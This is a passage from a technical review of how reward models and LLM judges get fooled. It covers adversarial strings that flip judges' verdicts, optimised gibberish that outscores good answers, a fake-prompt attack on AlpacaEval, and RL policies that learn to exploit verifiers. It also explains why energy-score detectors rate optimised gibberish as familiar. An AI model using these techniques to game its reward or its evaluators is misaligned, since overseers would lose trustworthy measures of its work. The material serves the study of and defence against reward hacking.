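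Larger judges did not reliably accept fewer empty answers. In the Qwen2.5 family, the acceptance rate rose between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The smallest model rejected most of the empty answers, but its verdicts on ordinary answers barely agreed with people's. Asking for written reasoning and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Training on examples worked much better. The researchers took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the opening sentence of each, labelled these as wrong and added them to the training data. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.1% of the empty answers.

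Some judges also give high scores to longer gibberish. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found this in *From Accuracy to Robustness* while training a policy on mathematics problems. They had fine-tuned a small verifier, which made it more accurate on ordinary answers. After about 450 training iterations the reward surged, and the share of answers that GPT-4o marked correct later fell steeply. The policy had learned, without a token mapping, to write either a single symbol or long stretches of meaningless text.

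They then tested a range of verifiers on 13 kinds of bad answer to 471 problems. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters or more accepted none of the gibberish. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 accepted 20.8% of it, and General-Verifier, which was trained to verify answers, accepted 18.1%, so an attacker could fool either model with little searching. The xVerify models, which give a verdict without writing out any reasoning, were the most robust and accepted at most 0.2%. When a policy was trained against one of them, the policy's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout training.

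*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) searched for short strings that turn a judge's verdict on a wrong answer from no to yes. The strings came from each judge's own predictions of the text that might follow a question. Across six general-purpose judges and four datasets, at least one string in the pool worked on more than 90% of the wrong answers in 22 of the 24 combinations. That is a worst case, because a pool could hold hundreds of strings. The median string worked only 30.3% of the time. In these tests, each string replaced the whole response. When Li and colleagues appended strings to a complete wrong answer instead, the rate was 58.1% for Omni-Judge, a specialised mathematics judge, 27.5% for a small Llama model and at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges.

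Some of these strings also worked on a reward model. Li and colleagues took strings found on a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge and tried them on a 70-billion-parameter Llama-based reward model that scores from 1 to 5. The share of bad responses scoring 4 or higher rose from 37.7% to 80.9%. The transfer may have been so much stronger than in Adv-RM because both models come from the Llama family. The strings would also be hard to catch with a detector that looks for improbable text. Their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, was between 1 and 100, compared with a million or more for strings built by gradient-based attacks.

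In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) won high scores from GPT-4 by confusing it about what it was judging. Their attack is sometimes grouped with these experiments, but it does not establish that GPT-4 scores gibberish highly. They submitted one fixed response to all 805 instructions of AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a reference model's. The response imitated the layout of the judge's prompt, so that GPT-4 appeared to be comparing two empty answers to a different instruction. It reached a win rate of 86.5% after the benchmark's correction for length. Plain text urging the judge to pick it won less than 1% of the time, and an optimised suffix of nonsense also failed.

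GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4 are now well behind the current models. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested two open judges released in 2026 on 14 kinds of degenerate answer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone bracket on 84.7% of 471 problems but almost never accepted the other patterns. Qwen3.8-27B accepted one pattern on 1.5% of problems, another on 0.4%, and none of the other twelve, including random gibberish. Two models from one developer are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a recently released judge can still accept degenerate answers. The audit also used a fixed list of strings, so it doesn't show what a search against Qwen3.8-27B would find.

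### What an ordinary policy would come across

A flaw matters in training only if the policy writes the text that triggers it. To predict which flaws would matter, Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the starting policy writes a pattern by how often the judge accepts it, and called the product the pattern's exposure. With 256 responses per training step, a pattern that appears in 1% of responses and that the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about 1.5 times per step.

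They trained a small policy in 36 runs against seven judges, and it exploited a pattern in 12 runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. No pattern that started below 1.92 rewards per step became common in these runs. All 12 cases came from hard problems, where an accepted trick is often one of the few rewarded responses in its group, so GRPO gives it a large advantage.

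Exposure also helps to explain why Huang and colleagues' policy exploited their fine-tuned verifier but never the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter judge it was made from, even though that judge accepted plenty of bad answers in their test. Lyu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned version accepted a lone bracket on 63% of problems and the original on only 13%. Policies with the same starting point therefore received far more reward for brackets under the fine-tuned judge.

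Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns in the policy's fine-tuning data to get any exploitation. Without planting, only 19 of 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 patterns, which gives an exposure below 0.03 even if a judge accepted every one. Policies can still learn exploitation in other ways. Huang and colleagues started from a larger base model that had no chat training, and such a model may well ramble often enough for training to reinforce high-scoring gibberish. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, warn that audits on fixed outputs may understate the problem, because the policy's responses change during training. In one study they cite, the share of wrong answers that a verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger.

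TOMPA's token table turns everything the attack policy writes into nonsense before it reaches the reward model, so training can compare the scores of different nonsense responses from the first step. A normal policy would first have to move away from fluent text, through half-garbled responses that may score badly. The GPT-2 policies that wrote strings of praise words did this, but their reward came from a much cruder classifier.

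TOMPA also ran without a KL penalty. At $\beta=0.02$, as calculated earlier, the penalty on just 100 very improbable tokens would exceed the gibberish's reward gain over GPT-5, and TOMPA's strings can be 20 times as long. Repetition would reduce the penalty, because a language model soon comes to predict a repeated fragment, but the penalty would probably still outweigh the gain. TOMPA's success rates are therefore evidence about the reward models, but little evidence of how often RLHF with a normal penalty would lead to such strings.

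The evidence on reward models themselves is also narrow. TOMPA targets two 8-billion-parameter models from the same Skywork series, and Adv-RM adds three models from two developers. Neither search had to get past a detector. TOMPA's objective did not reward strings for resembling ordinary text, so catching all of them would show only that a detector works when the optimiser does not take it into account.

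## Theory of why scores can be high where there are no data

These searches show that reward models can score gibberish above good answers, but not why. Training may leave parts of the network uncorrected, so that its scores for strange text are partly due to chance. The network may also learn a real pattern in people's preferences, such as a liking for detail, and apply it far beyond the range where it holds. Or the errors may be ordinary, and optimisation finds the largest ones. All three explanations can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about what high-scoring gibberish looks like and whether a second reward model would also score it highly.

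### Weights that training never corrected

The last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the entries of $h(x,y)$, the network's internal state at the last token of the response:

$$r(x,y)=w\cdot h(x,y)+b$$

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, worked out how strongly each preference pair changes the weights $w$. If $d$ is the gap between the two scores, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss for one pair is

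$$\nabla_w\mathcal{L}=-\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\,\big[h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)\big]$$

If some number in $h$ is the same for both responses in every pair, their difference in that number is always zero, so the loss never changes that number's weight.

In a made-up network with two features, the first measures helpfulness, and training has given it a weight of 2. The second is zero for every response in the training data, and its weight happened to start at 0.3.

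| Response | Helpfulness | Second feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Poor answer | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 50 | 13 |

The good answer scores 4 points higher than the poor one, so the loss is only 0.018 and further training would change little. The gibberish loses 2 points for helpfulness but gains 15 from the second feature, for a total of 13. If that feature's starting weight had been −0.3 instead of 0.3, the gibberish would have scored −17 with exactly the same training loss. Under this theory, scores for strange text should therefore be erratic rather than consistently high.

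Real reward models are less extreme. In Llama-3.1-8B, $h$ has 4,096 entries, and the 26 million pairs behind the Skywork model almost certainly vary at least a little in every direction. But training corrects the model slowly along directions in which the pairs hardly differ. Xie and colleagues confirmed that, among pairs with similar prediction errors, the gradient grew with the distance between the two answers' vectors. They wanted to improve learning from nearly identical answers, and did not test gibberish. Most of the network's 8 billion parameters also lie below the last layer, where preference data can leave much more of the model's behaviour undetermined.

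A reward model's scores depend partly on the pretrained network it starts from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten open reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. When asked for the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based models ranked words about achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The difference remained when the researchers trained their own reward models on both bases with identical preference data and settings. These are ordinary words, so the effect on gibberish could be larger or smaller.

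In the same study, Christian and colleagues found a clear case of high scores without data, although in an unusual kind of reward model. The reward was the logarithm of the ratio between two language models' probabilities, and it gave extreme values to junk tokens that neither model would ever write. For example, if one model gives a token a probability of $10^{-12}$ and the other $10^{-9}$, the log ratio is 6.9, whereas probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4 give only 0.69. They fixed this by multiplying each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models, which makes the junk token's score negligible. A standard reward model doesn't output these probabilities, so the same correction would need a separate language model.

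### Extrapolation far from the data

A well-known theorem seems to make matters worse. It concerns ReLU networks, whose units replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every output is a linear function plus a constant. Multiply an input $x$ by a larger and larger number $\alpha$, and eventually $\alpha x$ stays in one region for good. From there on, the output for class $k$ is

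$$f_k(\alpha x)=\alpha\,V_k\cdot x+a_k$$

As $\alpha$ grows, the gap between the score of the class with the steepest slope and the other scores grows in proportion, so the classifier's confidence in that class approaches 100%. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this happens for almost every $x$, provided no two classes have the same slope in a region.

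If a reward model were a ReLU network, its single output, the score, would usually go to plus or minus infinity as the input moved along a straight line away from the origin. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves a related result, that simple ReLU networks trained by gradient descent become linear along any direction from the origin. Neither result implies that the slope is positive, so a very strange input could just as well have a very low score.

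The theorem carries over only partly to reward models, because it needs unbounded inputs. Hein and colleagues note that it therefore does not directly cover images, whose pixel values have limits. Text is also bounded. A response consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so with a length limit there are finitely many responses and their scores have a maximum. Language models also contain attention layers and smooth activation functions, so they are not piecewise linear.

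Normalisation layers also limit $h$. Just before the last layer, Llama divides the vector by its root mean square, so the squares of its 4,096 entries add up to 4,096. Learned constants then rescale each entry. If those constants were all 1, a single feature could reach at most 64. The 50 in the example would be possible, but its square would make up 2,500 of the 4,096 total.

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one normalisation layer keeps a network's expected output finite at any distance from the training data, whereas without one, some datasets lead to unlimited growth. The proof covers infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on squared error, and its bound grows with the size of the dataset. It does not rule out a score as high as the +43.78 of the optimised gibberish. The paper also shows that the architecture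 alone gives no guarantee, because networks with normalisation layers can fit the training data perfectly and still have arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere. The guarantee comes from the solution that gradient descent reaches.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text models on eight datasets. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions moved toward a constant, usually close to the best guess a model could make without seeing the input. The unfamiliar inputs produced weaker internal signals, so the network's fixed bias terms largely determined the output. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine what that constant is, because it depends only on differences between scores.

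Random token strings fit this pattern well. Zhang and colleagues scored eight of them per prompt on the Llama-based Skywork model. The lowest of the eight averaged −4.16 and the highest −2.33, a narrow range given that the model's scores for other text span dozens of points. Kang and colleagues list adversarial inputs as an exception to the drift, and TOMPA's strings are adversarial.

### Real patterns carried too far

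Some high-scoring text exaggerates something that people do like. Suppose that people prefer 400-word answers to 100-word ones, and that the network has learned to add 0.01 points per word. If the score kept rising at that rate, a 2,000-word answer would get 16 points more than a 400-word one, even though readers would find it too long. Here the weight is right for the training data but wrong for much longer answers.

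Apologies are another example. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing them, and the policy exploited this until training collapsed. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) trained policies against process reward models, which score each step of a solution. The policies reached near-perfect scores while their accuracy stagnated, and part of the gain in score came from changes in style. The praise words that GPT-2 repeated in the 2019 experiments are probably an example too, since "easily" and "instantly" suggest a happy customer.

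If reward models rely on surface patterns, training them to ignore wording should make them more robust. *reWordBench* (2025) tested this by training a reward model to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase. The model became more robust to paraphrasing and to other kinds of changes it wasn't trained on.

Length does not explain why TOMPA's strings score so high, because the random strings were just as long and scored far lower. A subtler pattern might explain it, such as punctuation or formatting that tends to accompany good answers, but we would have to look inside the network to find it.

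### Which tokens and features raise the score

A complete search is possible for one-token answers. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 models and 256,000 for Gemma models. In all ten reward models, most tokens scored low and a few scored much higher. One Llama-based model gave its highest score to "freedom" and many of its lowest to code fragments such as ".assertFalse".

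Common words also tended to score higher. For the question about the greatest thing, they did so in eight of the ten models, and in five after the researchers adjusted for the fact that common words are often positive. The researchers suspect that the probabilities the base model assigns to text still influence the reward. This influence should lower the scores of most gibberish, which is again consistent with the low scores of the random strings.

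They also used gradients to search for longer answers that would score highly on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma-based model. For a question about the best thing ever, one search ended with a string that included "authentic Love" and "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" It scored +9.68, while the single token "LOVE" had scored 4.56 on the one-word version of the question. The string is ungrammatical but made of pleasant words, which suggests that the model extended a real pattern beyond where it holds. Searches for the lowest scores returned code fragments, whereas TOMPA's highest-scoring strings for the Skywork models are full of them. The models, search methods and string lengths all differed, so either kind of gibberish may be easy to find with the right search.

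In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) found directions in the $h$ of an earlier Llama-based Skywork model that corresponded to six qualities of a text. All six pointed partly the same way as $w$, with cosines including 0.34 for agreement and 0.32 for verbosity (1 would mean exactly the same direction). Adding more of a direction to $h$ raised the score linearly.

I would not rely on this as evidence that the model rewards agreement and length without limit. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet both directions raised the score, so the six directions probably share something that has little to do with their labels. For every quality, the rise in score was about 2.9 times the cosine, which is what simple arithmetic gives if the added vector reaches the last layer almost unchanged. In that case, the straight lines would be little evidence of how the network responds to actual text. When Nadaf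 directly compared longer and shorter answers, the same model scored the longer ones lower, although there were only three pairs.

Nadaf's main result is a warning against inferring what caused a score from each component's contribution to it. The score is a sum, so it splits exactly into contributions from each layer, and the last few layers contributed most. But when Nadaf swapped a component's activity between a preferred and a rejected answer, early or middle layers often mattered much more. Ranking components by contribution and by the effect of swapping gave an average correlation of −0.26 on the Skywork model and −0.03 on a second reward model, with three answer pairs tested on each. A component's contribution to a gibberish string's score may therefore not tell us what caused that score.

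Sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's internal state as a small number of active features, are another option. *SAFER* (2025) used one to find safety-related features in a reward model, and *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) built one into the reward model so that each score traces back to a few features. Both used ordinary preference data. No published study seems to have applied these tools to gibberish found by an optimiser.

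### How a search selects the largest errors

Optimisation can exploit errors whatever their source. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that a proxy may track quality on the training data while strong optimisation selects the examples where it does not.

Suppose that each response's score is its true quality plus an error, and that the errors $X_1,\dots,X_K$ of $K$ responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $M$ be the largest error. For any $\lambda>0$,

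$$e^{\lambda\mathbb{E}[M]}\le\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda M}\big]\le\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda X_i}\big]=K\,e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality. The second holds because $e^{\lambda M}$ is one of the terms in the sum and the others are positive. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[M]\le\frac{\ln K}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2}$$

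The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda=\sqrt{2\ln K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}$. If the errors are independent, the true average lies somewhat below this bound and grows at nearly the same rate. The largest of a thousand draws averages about $3.2\sigma$ and the largest of a million about $4.9\sigma$, so the returns from blind sampling diminish quickly.

A reward model's score is the text's quality plus some error, so picking the highest score selects for both. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of the gain in score is a gain in quality. But gibberish strings are all worthless, so quality hardly varies among them and almost all of the gain is error.

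The random strings give a rough value for $\sigma$. Eight draws from a normal distribution span $2.85\sigma$ on average, and the averages of −4.16 and −2.33 are 1.83 points apart, so $\sigma$ is about 0.64. GPT-5's average of +17.48 is 20.9 points, or more than 32 standard deviations, above the random average of −3.42. Under the normal assumption, a random string would score that high about once in $10^{231}$ draws. One pass through TOMPA's 10,000 training prompts produces 80,000 strings. The best of 80,000 random strings for a single prompt would score about −0.6.

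So TOMPA succeeded because its search was guided, not because it tried many strings. The same assumption implies that such strings are plentiful, because even at one in $10^{231}$, more than $10^{9{,}700}$ of the possible sequences would score above GPT-5's average. We shouldn't take these figures literally, since eight draws per prompt are little evidence about a curve 32 standard deviations out, and the normalisation of $h$ caps the score somewhere. Still, they suggest that high-scoring gibberish can exist without any special mechanism if errors vary from string to string, and that a search that follows rising scores can find it.

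With the Qwen-based Skywork model, 1% of the random strings scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, even though the gap is about 21 standard deviations. Even the best of eight random strings averaged only −6.87, so this apparent counterexample is probably due to one or two of GPT-5's answers scoring very low.

### Light and heavy tails

The normal assumption matters because a few enormous errors would change what a KL penalty can do. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the starting policy's rewards have a heavy tail, some policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, by very rarely producing responses with extremely high rewards.

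Suppose a policy writes responses with rewards above $t$ a fraction $10/t$ of the time, and otherwise behaves like the starting policy. That adds at least 10 points to its average reward. The KL divergence depends on how rare such responses were to begin with:

| Reward threshold $t$ | Share of extreme responses | KL if the starting chance is $t^{-3}$ (heavy tail) | KL if the starting chance is $e^{-t}$ (light tail) |
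|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |

Gaining the 10 points takes almost no KL divergence with the heavy tail, but about 10 nats with the light tail, however the policy spreads them. If the extreme rewards are all errors, the policy in the heavy-tailed case is no better than the one it started from. This outcome is called catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

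Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the best policy's true quality grow without limit. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, quality fell under strong optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think this is because error and quality are not independent in practice. In one of their examples, errors average zero at every level of quality but vary only among mediocre responses, so selecting for the highest sum of quality and error yields mediocre responses. Selection would similarly favour gibberish if errors vary more for meaningless text than for good answers.

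They also measured the tails of the score distributions of two real reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling-RM-7B-alpha. The OpenAssistant model's scores for 30,000 random strings looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but its scores looked roughly normal for 16,000 responses that began with five random tokens and continued with text from Llama 7B-chat.

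A gradient-guided search for high-scoring strings on Starling found little. The best string scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the chat model's responses, and its log probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points for a KL divergence of 13 nats. The search was limited to strings of 133 tokens and 1,000 steps, and the paper says a stronger method might reveal heavier tails.

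TOMPA is a stronger method and produced much higher scores, but on different models with different scales. Its results also don't show a heavy tail in the relevant sense, which is about the scores of responses the starting policy would generate, because that policy would practically never generate TOMPA's strings.

### What the evidence favours

The best-supported explanation for gibberish found by search is that preference data only weakly constrain the reward model's scores on such text, and the search selects the strings that score high. This explains why random strings get low, tightly clustered scores, why blind sampling fails, and why scores climb steadily during TOMPA's training. The padding, apologies and praise words that appear in ordinary training runs are better explained by the reward model extending learned patterns too far. Hein and colleagues' theorem shows that training on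 familiar inputs need not constrain a network's outputs on other inputs, but it doesn't predict which strings will score high.

No study found so far settles the question, partly because the explanations overlap. For example, a code fragment might score highly because of a chance weight or because code blocks often appear in good answers. Reward models with different starting weights should share learned patterns but not accidents, so attacks that transfer poorly between models would suggest chance weights. Adv-RM's attacks did transfer poorly, but this is weak evidence because its search deliberately looked for disagreement between models.

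A more direct test would be to take the vector $h$ for a TOMPA string, remove the part that lies in directions where the training pairs hardly vary, and compute the score again. If the score fell sharply, weakly constrained weights would be the main cause of the high score. If it stayed high, the score would come from something the reward model had learned from people's preferences.

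## Energy scores tested on fixed shifts in the text

A developer would want a warning when a reward model gives a high score to text unlike its training data. The energy score is the easiest detector to try because it needs only the numbers that a model already outputs. Liu, Owens and colleagues proposed it for image classifiers in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020).

### Energy in a classifier

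A classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ numbers for an input $x$, called logits. To get probabilities, it exponentiates each logit and divides by the total. The energy is minus the logarithm of that total:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{f_i(x)}$$

The largest logit dominates the sum, so the energy is close to minus the largest logit. High energy is supposed to mean an unfamiliar input.

The reason lies in the training loss. For an image of class $y$, the loss is

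$$\mathcal{L}=-f_y(x)+\log\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f_j(x)}$$

Training raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others. Suppose an image starts with three logits of 0, which gives an energy of $-\log 3$, or −1.1. If training moves the logits to 4, −2 and −2, the energy falls to −4.0. Training does not adjust the logits this way for an image unlike any in the training set, so its largest logit should usually be smaller and its energy higher.

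The classifier's top probability loses much of this information. In one example from Liu and colleagues, an ordinary image and an unfamiliar one got nearly the same top probability (1.00 and 0.99) but different energies (−11.19 and −7.11). Across six sets of unfamiliar images, using energy instead of the top probability cut the share that passed as ordinary from 51% to 33%, with the threshold set to keep 95% of ordinary images. Fine-tuning the classifier to give high energy to a large collection of other images cut the share to 3.3%, but this requires examples of unfamiliar inputs.

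The loss doesn't determine the level of the energy, a gap in the argument that matters for reward models. Adding the same constant to all $K$ logits lowers the energy by that constant but leaves the loss unchanged. Trained networks tend to give familiar images low energy, but training on this loss doesn't guarantee it.

### Two responses in place of two classes

A reward model gives one number per response, so it has no set of logits to add up. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, got around this by treating the two responses in a pair as two classes. If their scores are $r_0$ and $r_1$, the energy of the pair is

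$$S=-\log\big(e^{r_0}+e^{r_1}\big)$$

They chose energy because many other detectors need the model's internal activations or its training data, which developers don't always release.

With only two terms, $S$ is never far from minus the higher score:

$$-\max(r_0,r_1)-\log 2\;\le\;S\;<\;-\max(r_0,r_1)$$

Since $\log 2$ is 0.69, and reward model scores can span dozens of points, $S$ in effect measures how low the better response scored. A high logit in a classifier suggests that an image resembles the training examples of some class, whereas a high reward is meant to show that people would like the response. The Bradley-Terry loss raises the score of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, even though both are in the training data. Two poor but ordinary answers can therefore have a high $S$.

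### Translated and scrambled summaries

LeVine and colleagues tested the idea on a DeBERTa reward model from the OpenAssistant project, which is far smaller than the Skywork models and scores summaries of English texts. To shift the text, they machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. The table gives averages over the three languages.

| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | FPR@95 |
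|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | – | – |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 63.1% | 71.5% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 77.1% | 60.2% |

Accuracy is how often the model gave the higher score to the summary that people preferred. It fell 6.6 points when the responses were translated, but only 2 when the prompt was translated. The energy score detected these shifts weakly. The paper doesn't state which of the two conventions for FPR@95 it follows. Under either one, when only the responses were translated, a threshold that classified 95% of one kind of text correctly misclassified 71.5% of the other kind, which is too many errors for filtering training data.

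Calibration error measures how far the model's confidence is from its accuracy. Confidence is the Bradley-Terry probability that the higher-scoring response is the preferred one. If the model is 80% confident on a group of pairs and right on 65% of them, that group contributes an error of 15 percentage points, weighted by its size.

To vary the size of the shift, the researchers also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. At a 75% chance of an edit per word, one sentence began "titian am looking forward hearing spherule thoughts waxflower". Accuracy fell steadily as the edits increased. Confidence fell more slowly at first, so the model was overconfident on mildly damaged responses. Confidence then dropped sharply, and calibration was better on heavily scrambled responses than on untouched ones. Translation had about the same effect as a 15% chance of an edit, which is a mild shift.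 The energy score detected large shifts much better than small ones.

The good calibration on scrambled text is only partly reassuring. Low confidence is appropriate when two responses are equally meaningless, but LeVine and colleagues note that it isn't clear whether the original preference still holds once most of the words have changed. The finding also doesn't extend to text optimised by a search. The Llama-based Skywork model's scores imply near-certainty that TOMPA's gibberish is better than GPT-5's answers.

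Because $S$ is nearly minus the higher of the two scores, the AUROC of 72.8% means that in roughly 73% of comparisons, the higher-scoring of two English summaries scored above the higher-scoring of two translated ones. The detector worked to the extent that translation or scrambling lowered the scores. It would probably also catch random token strings, since they score low on the Skywork models.

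### Tests since 2023

No published study seems to have tested the energy score on a current reward model. The closest is *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025), which used the score as a baseline on text classifiers built from Llama 2 13B. These classifiers have two classes, so their energy has the same form as $S$.

Results varied widely by classifier and type of text. For a classifier trained to find toxic online comments, 96.4% of school mathematics problems passed as ordinary comments when the threshold accepted 95% of real ones. The AUROC was 54.8%, barely better than guessing, even though mathematics problems look very different from online comments. For a classifier of harmful chatbot answers, 47.4% of the same problems passed. That classifier did worse on unfamiliar text closer to the training data, about 92% of which passed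 in both tests.

Abbas and colleagues got much better results by training a detector on examples of unfamiliar text written by a larger language model. No mathematics problems passed this detector with either classifier. They also applied the method to Starling-RM-7B-alpha, a reward model that is good at judging chat and poor at judging reasoning. A single extra layer on the frozen model's internal state distinguished chat from reasoning with 94.8% accuracy. They did not try the energy score on Starling, and they trained the extra layer on examples of the kind of text it had to find. A developer who doesn't know what the gibberish will look like can't easily supply such examples.

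### Why optimised text looks familiar

None of these tests used text optimised for reward. Optimisation creates a more basic problem, because $S$ falls whenever either score rises. The more a policy raises its reward, the more familiar the detector rates its text.

The figures below estimate how large the effect could be. I calculated them, without running an experiment, by putting the average scores that Zhang and colleagues report for the Llama-based Skywork model into LeVine and colleagues' formula. "Ordinary" means a GPT-5 answer, and "untrained" means the garbled text that TOMPA's attack policy produced before any training.

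| Pair of responses | Scores | $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| Two untrained garbled strings | −18.15, −18.15 | +17.5 |
| Two random strings | −3.42, −3.42 | +2.7 |
| Random string and ordinary answer | −3.42, +17.48 | −17.5 |
| Two ordinary answers | +17.48, +17.48 | −18.2 |
| Optimised gibberish and ordinary answer | +43.78, +17.48 | −43.8 |

A threshold of −10 would flag the first two pairs and pass the rest, including the optimised gibberish, which would score as by far the most familiar text in the table. During training, the attack policy moves from the top row to the bottom one, so its output would go from scoring as the strangest text to scoring as the most familiar without ever becoming readable.

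The result doesn't depend on averages. If we replace one of two copies of an ordinary answer with gibberish, $S$ falls whenever the gibberish scores higher than the answer it replaced, as all 800 strings in that attack did. The model's confidence doesn't help as a second check because it is also close to 100%.

The middle row shows a smaller weakness. A random string escapes if its partner is a good answer, because the higher score dominates. We can avoid this by computing the energy of one response at a time, but with a single term the formula reduces to $S=-r$, and the detector contains no information beyond the reward itself. Suppose a developer then subtracts $\lambda$ times the energy from the reward, hoping to discourage strange text:

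$$r-\lambda S=r+\lambda r=(1+\lambda)\,r$$

The term intended as a penalty acts as a bonus. With $\lambda=1$, it doubles the reward, which has the same effect on the best policy as halving the KL penalty.

### No common threshold across prompts

The threshold of −10 was also arbitrary. The constant $C(x)$, which the training loss leaves open, passes straight into the energy:

$$-\log\big(e^{r_0+C(x)}+e^{r_1+C(x)}\big)=S-C(x)$$

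If the network added 20 points to every response to one prompt, two random strings for that prompt would have an $S$ of −17.3, close to that of two ordinary answers to another prompt.

The scores of real reward models do vary a lot between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, studied six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including the Qwen-based Skywork model that TOMPA attacked. They chose a score threshold that kept the top 30% of responses on half of the HelpSteer dataset. On the other half, the same threshold kept 26% to 35%. On HelpSteer2, a later dataset, it kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. The answers in the two datasets come from different sources, so some of this change may reflect real differences in quality. But 34% to 64% of the variance in HelpSteer2 scores was between prompts, compared with almost none of the variance in human ratings.

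A developer could remove $C(x)$ by subtracting the average score of a few reference answers to the same prompt. This can make the scores less useful for choosing the best responses from a large pool. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the subtraction lowered the average helpfulness of the chosen responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4, so the differences between prompts are partly informative. For a detector, the subtraction would make thresholds comparable across prompts, but it would not solve the larger problem, because the gibberish would still score about 26 points above GPT-5's answers and have the lowest energy.

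### Limits on plausible scores

An obvious fix is to flag very low energy too, which amounts to setting an upper limit on plausible scores. On the Llama-based model, a limit of +31 would flag TOMPA's strongest strings but not a GPT-5 story that scored just below the limit, at +30.63.

Such a limit would not work for the Qwen-based model. It gave +18.50 to one of GPT-5's answers, while gibberish from the two attacks averaged +16.86 and +14.81, so any limit high enough to pass that answer would also pass the average gibberish string. A separate limit for each prompt would help, but in the one example of the permutation attack that Zhang and colleagues show for this model, the gibberish scored only 1.18 points higher than GPT-5's answer. Good answers to the same prompt could easily differ by more than that.

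Even on the Llama-based model, the limit works only because the search wasn't penalised for exceeding it. The attack policy's average score started below zero, so at some point in training it was writing gibberish that scored in the twenties. If responses above +31 received no reward, the policy could learn to write gibberish that scores +30. That would still be 12.5 points above GPT-5's average, which implies odds of about 270,000 to one in the gibberish's favour. Nobody seems to have run this search, but TOMPA's method doesn't depend on reaching extreme scores.

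Limiting the reward during training is a different use of the same idea, and the evidence for it is better. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With the raw reward, the score kept rising while the answers got worse. Capping the reward at 5 reduced the damage. So did their own method, which passes the score through a sigmoid after subtracting the score $r_{\text{ref}}$ of a reference answer:

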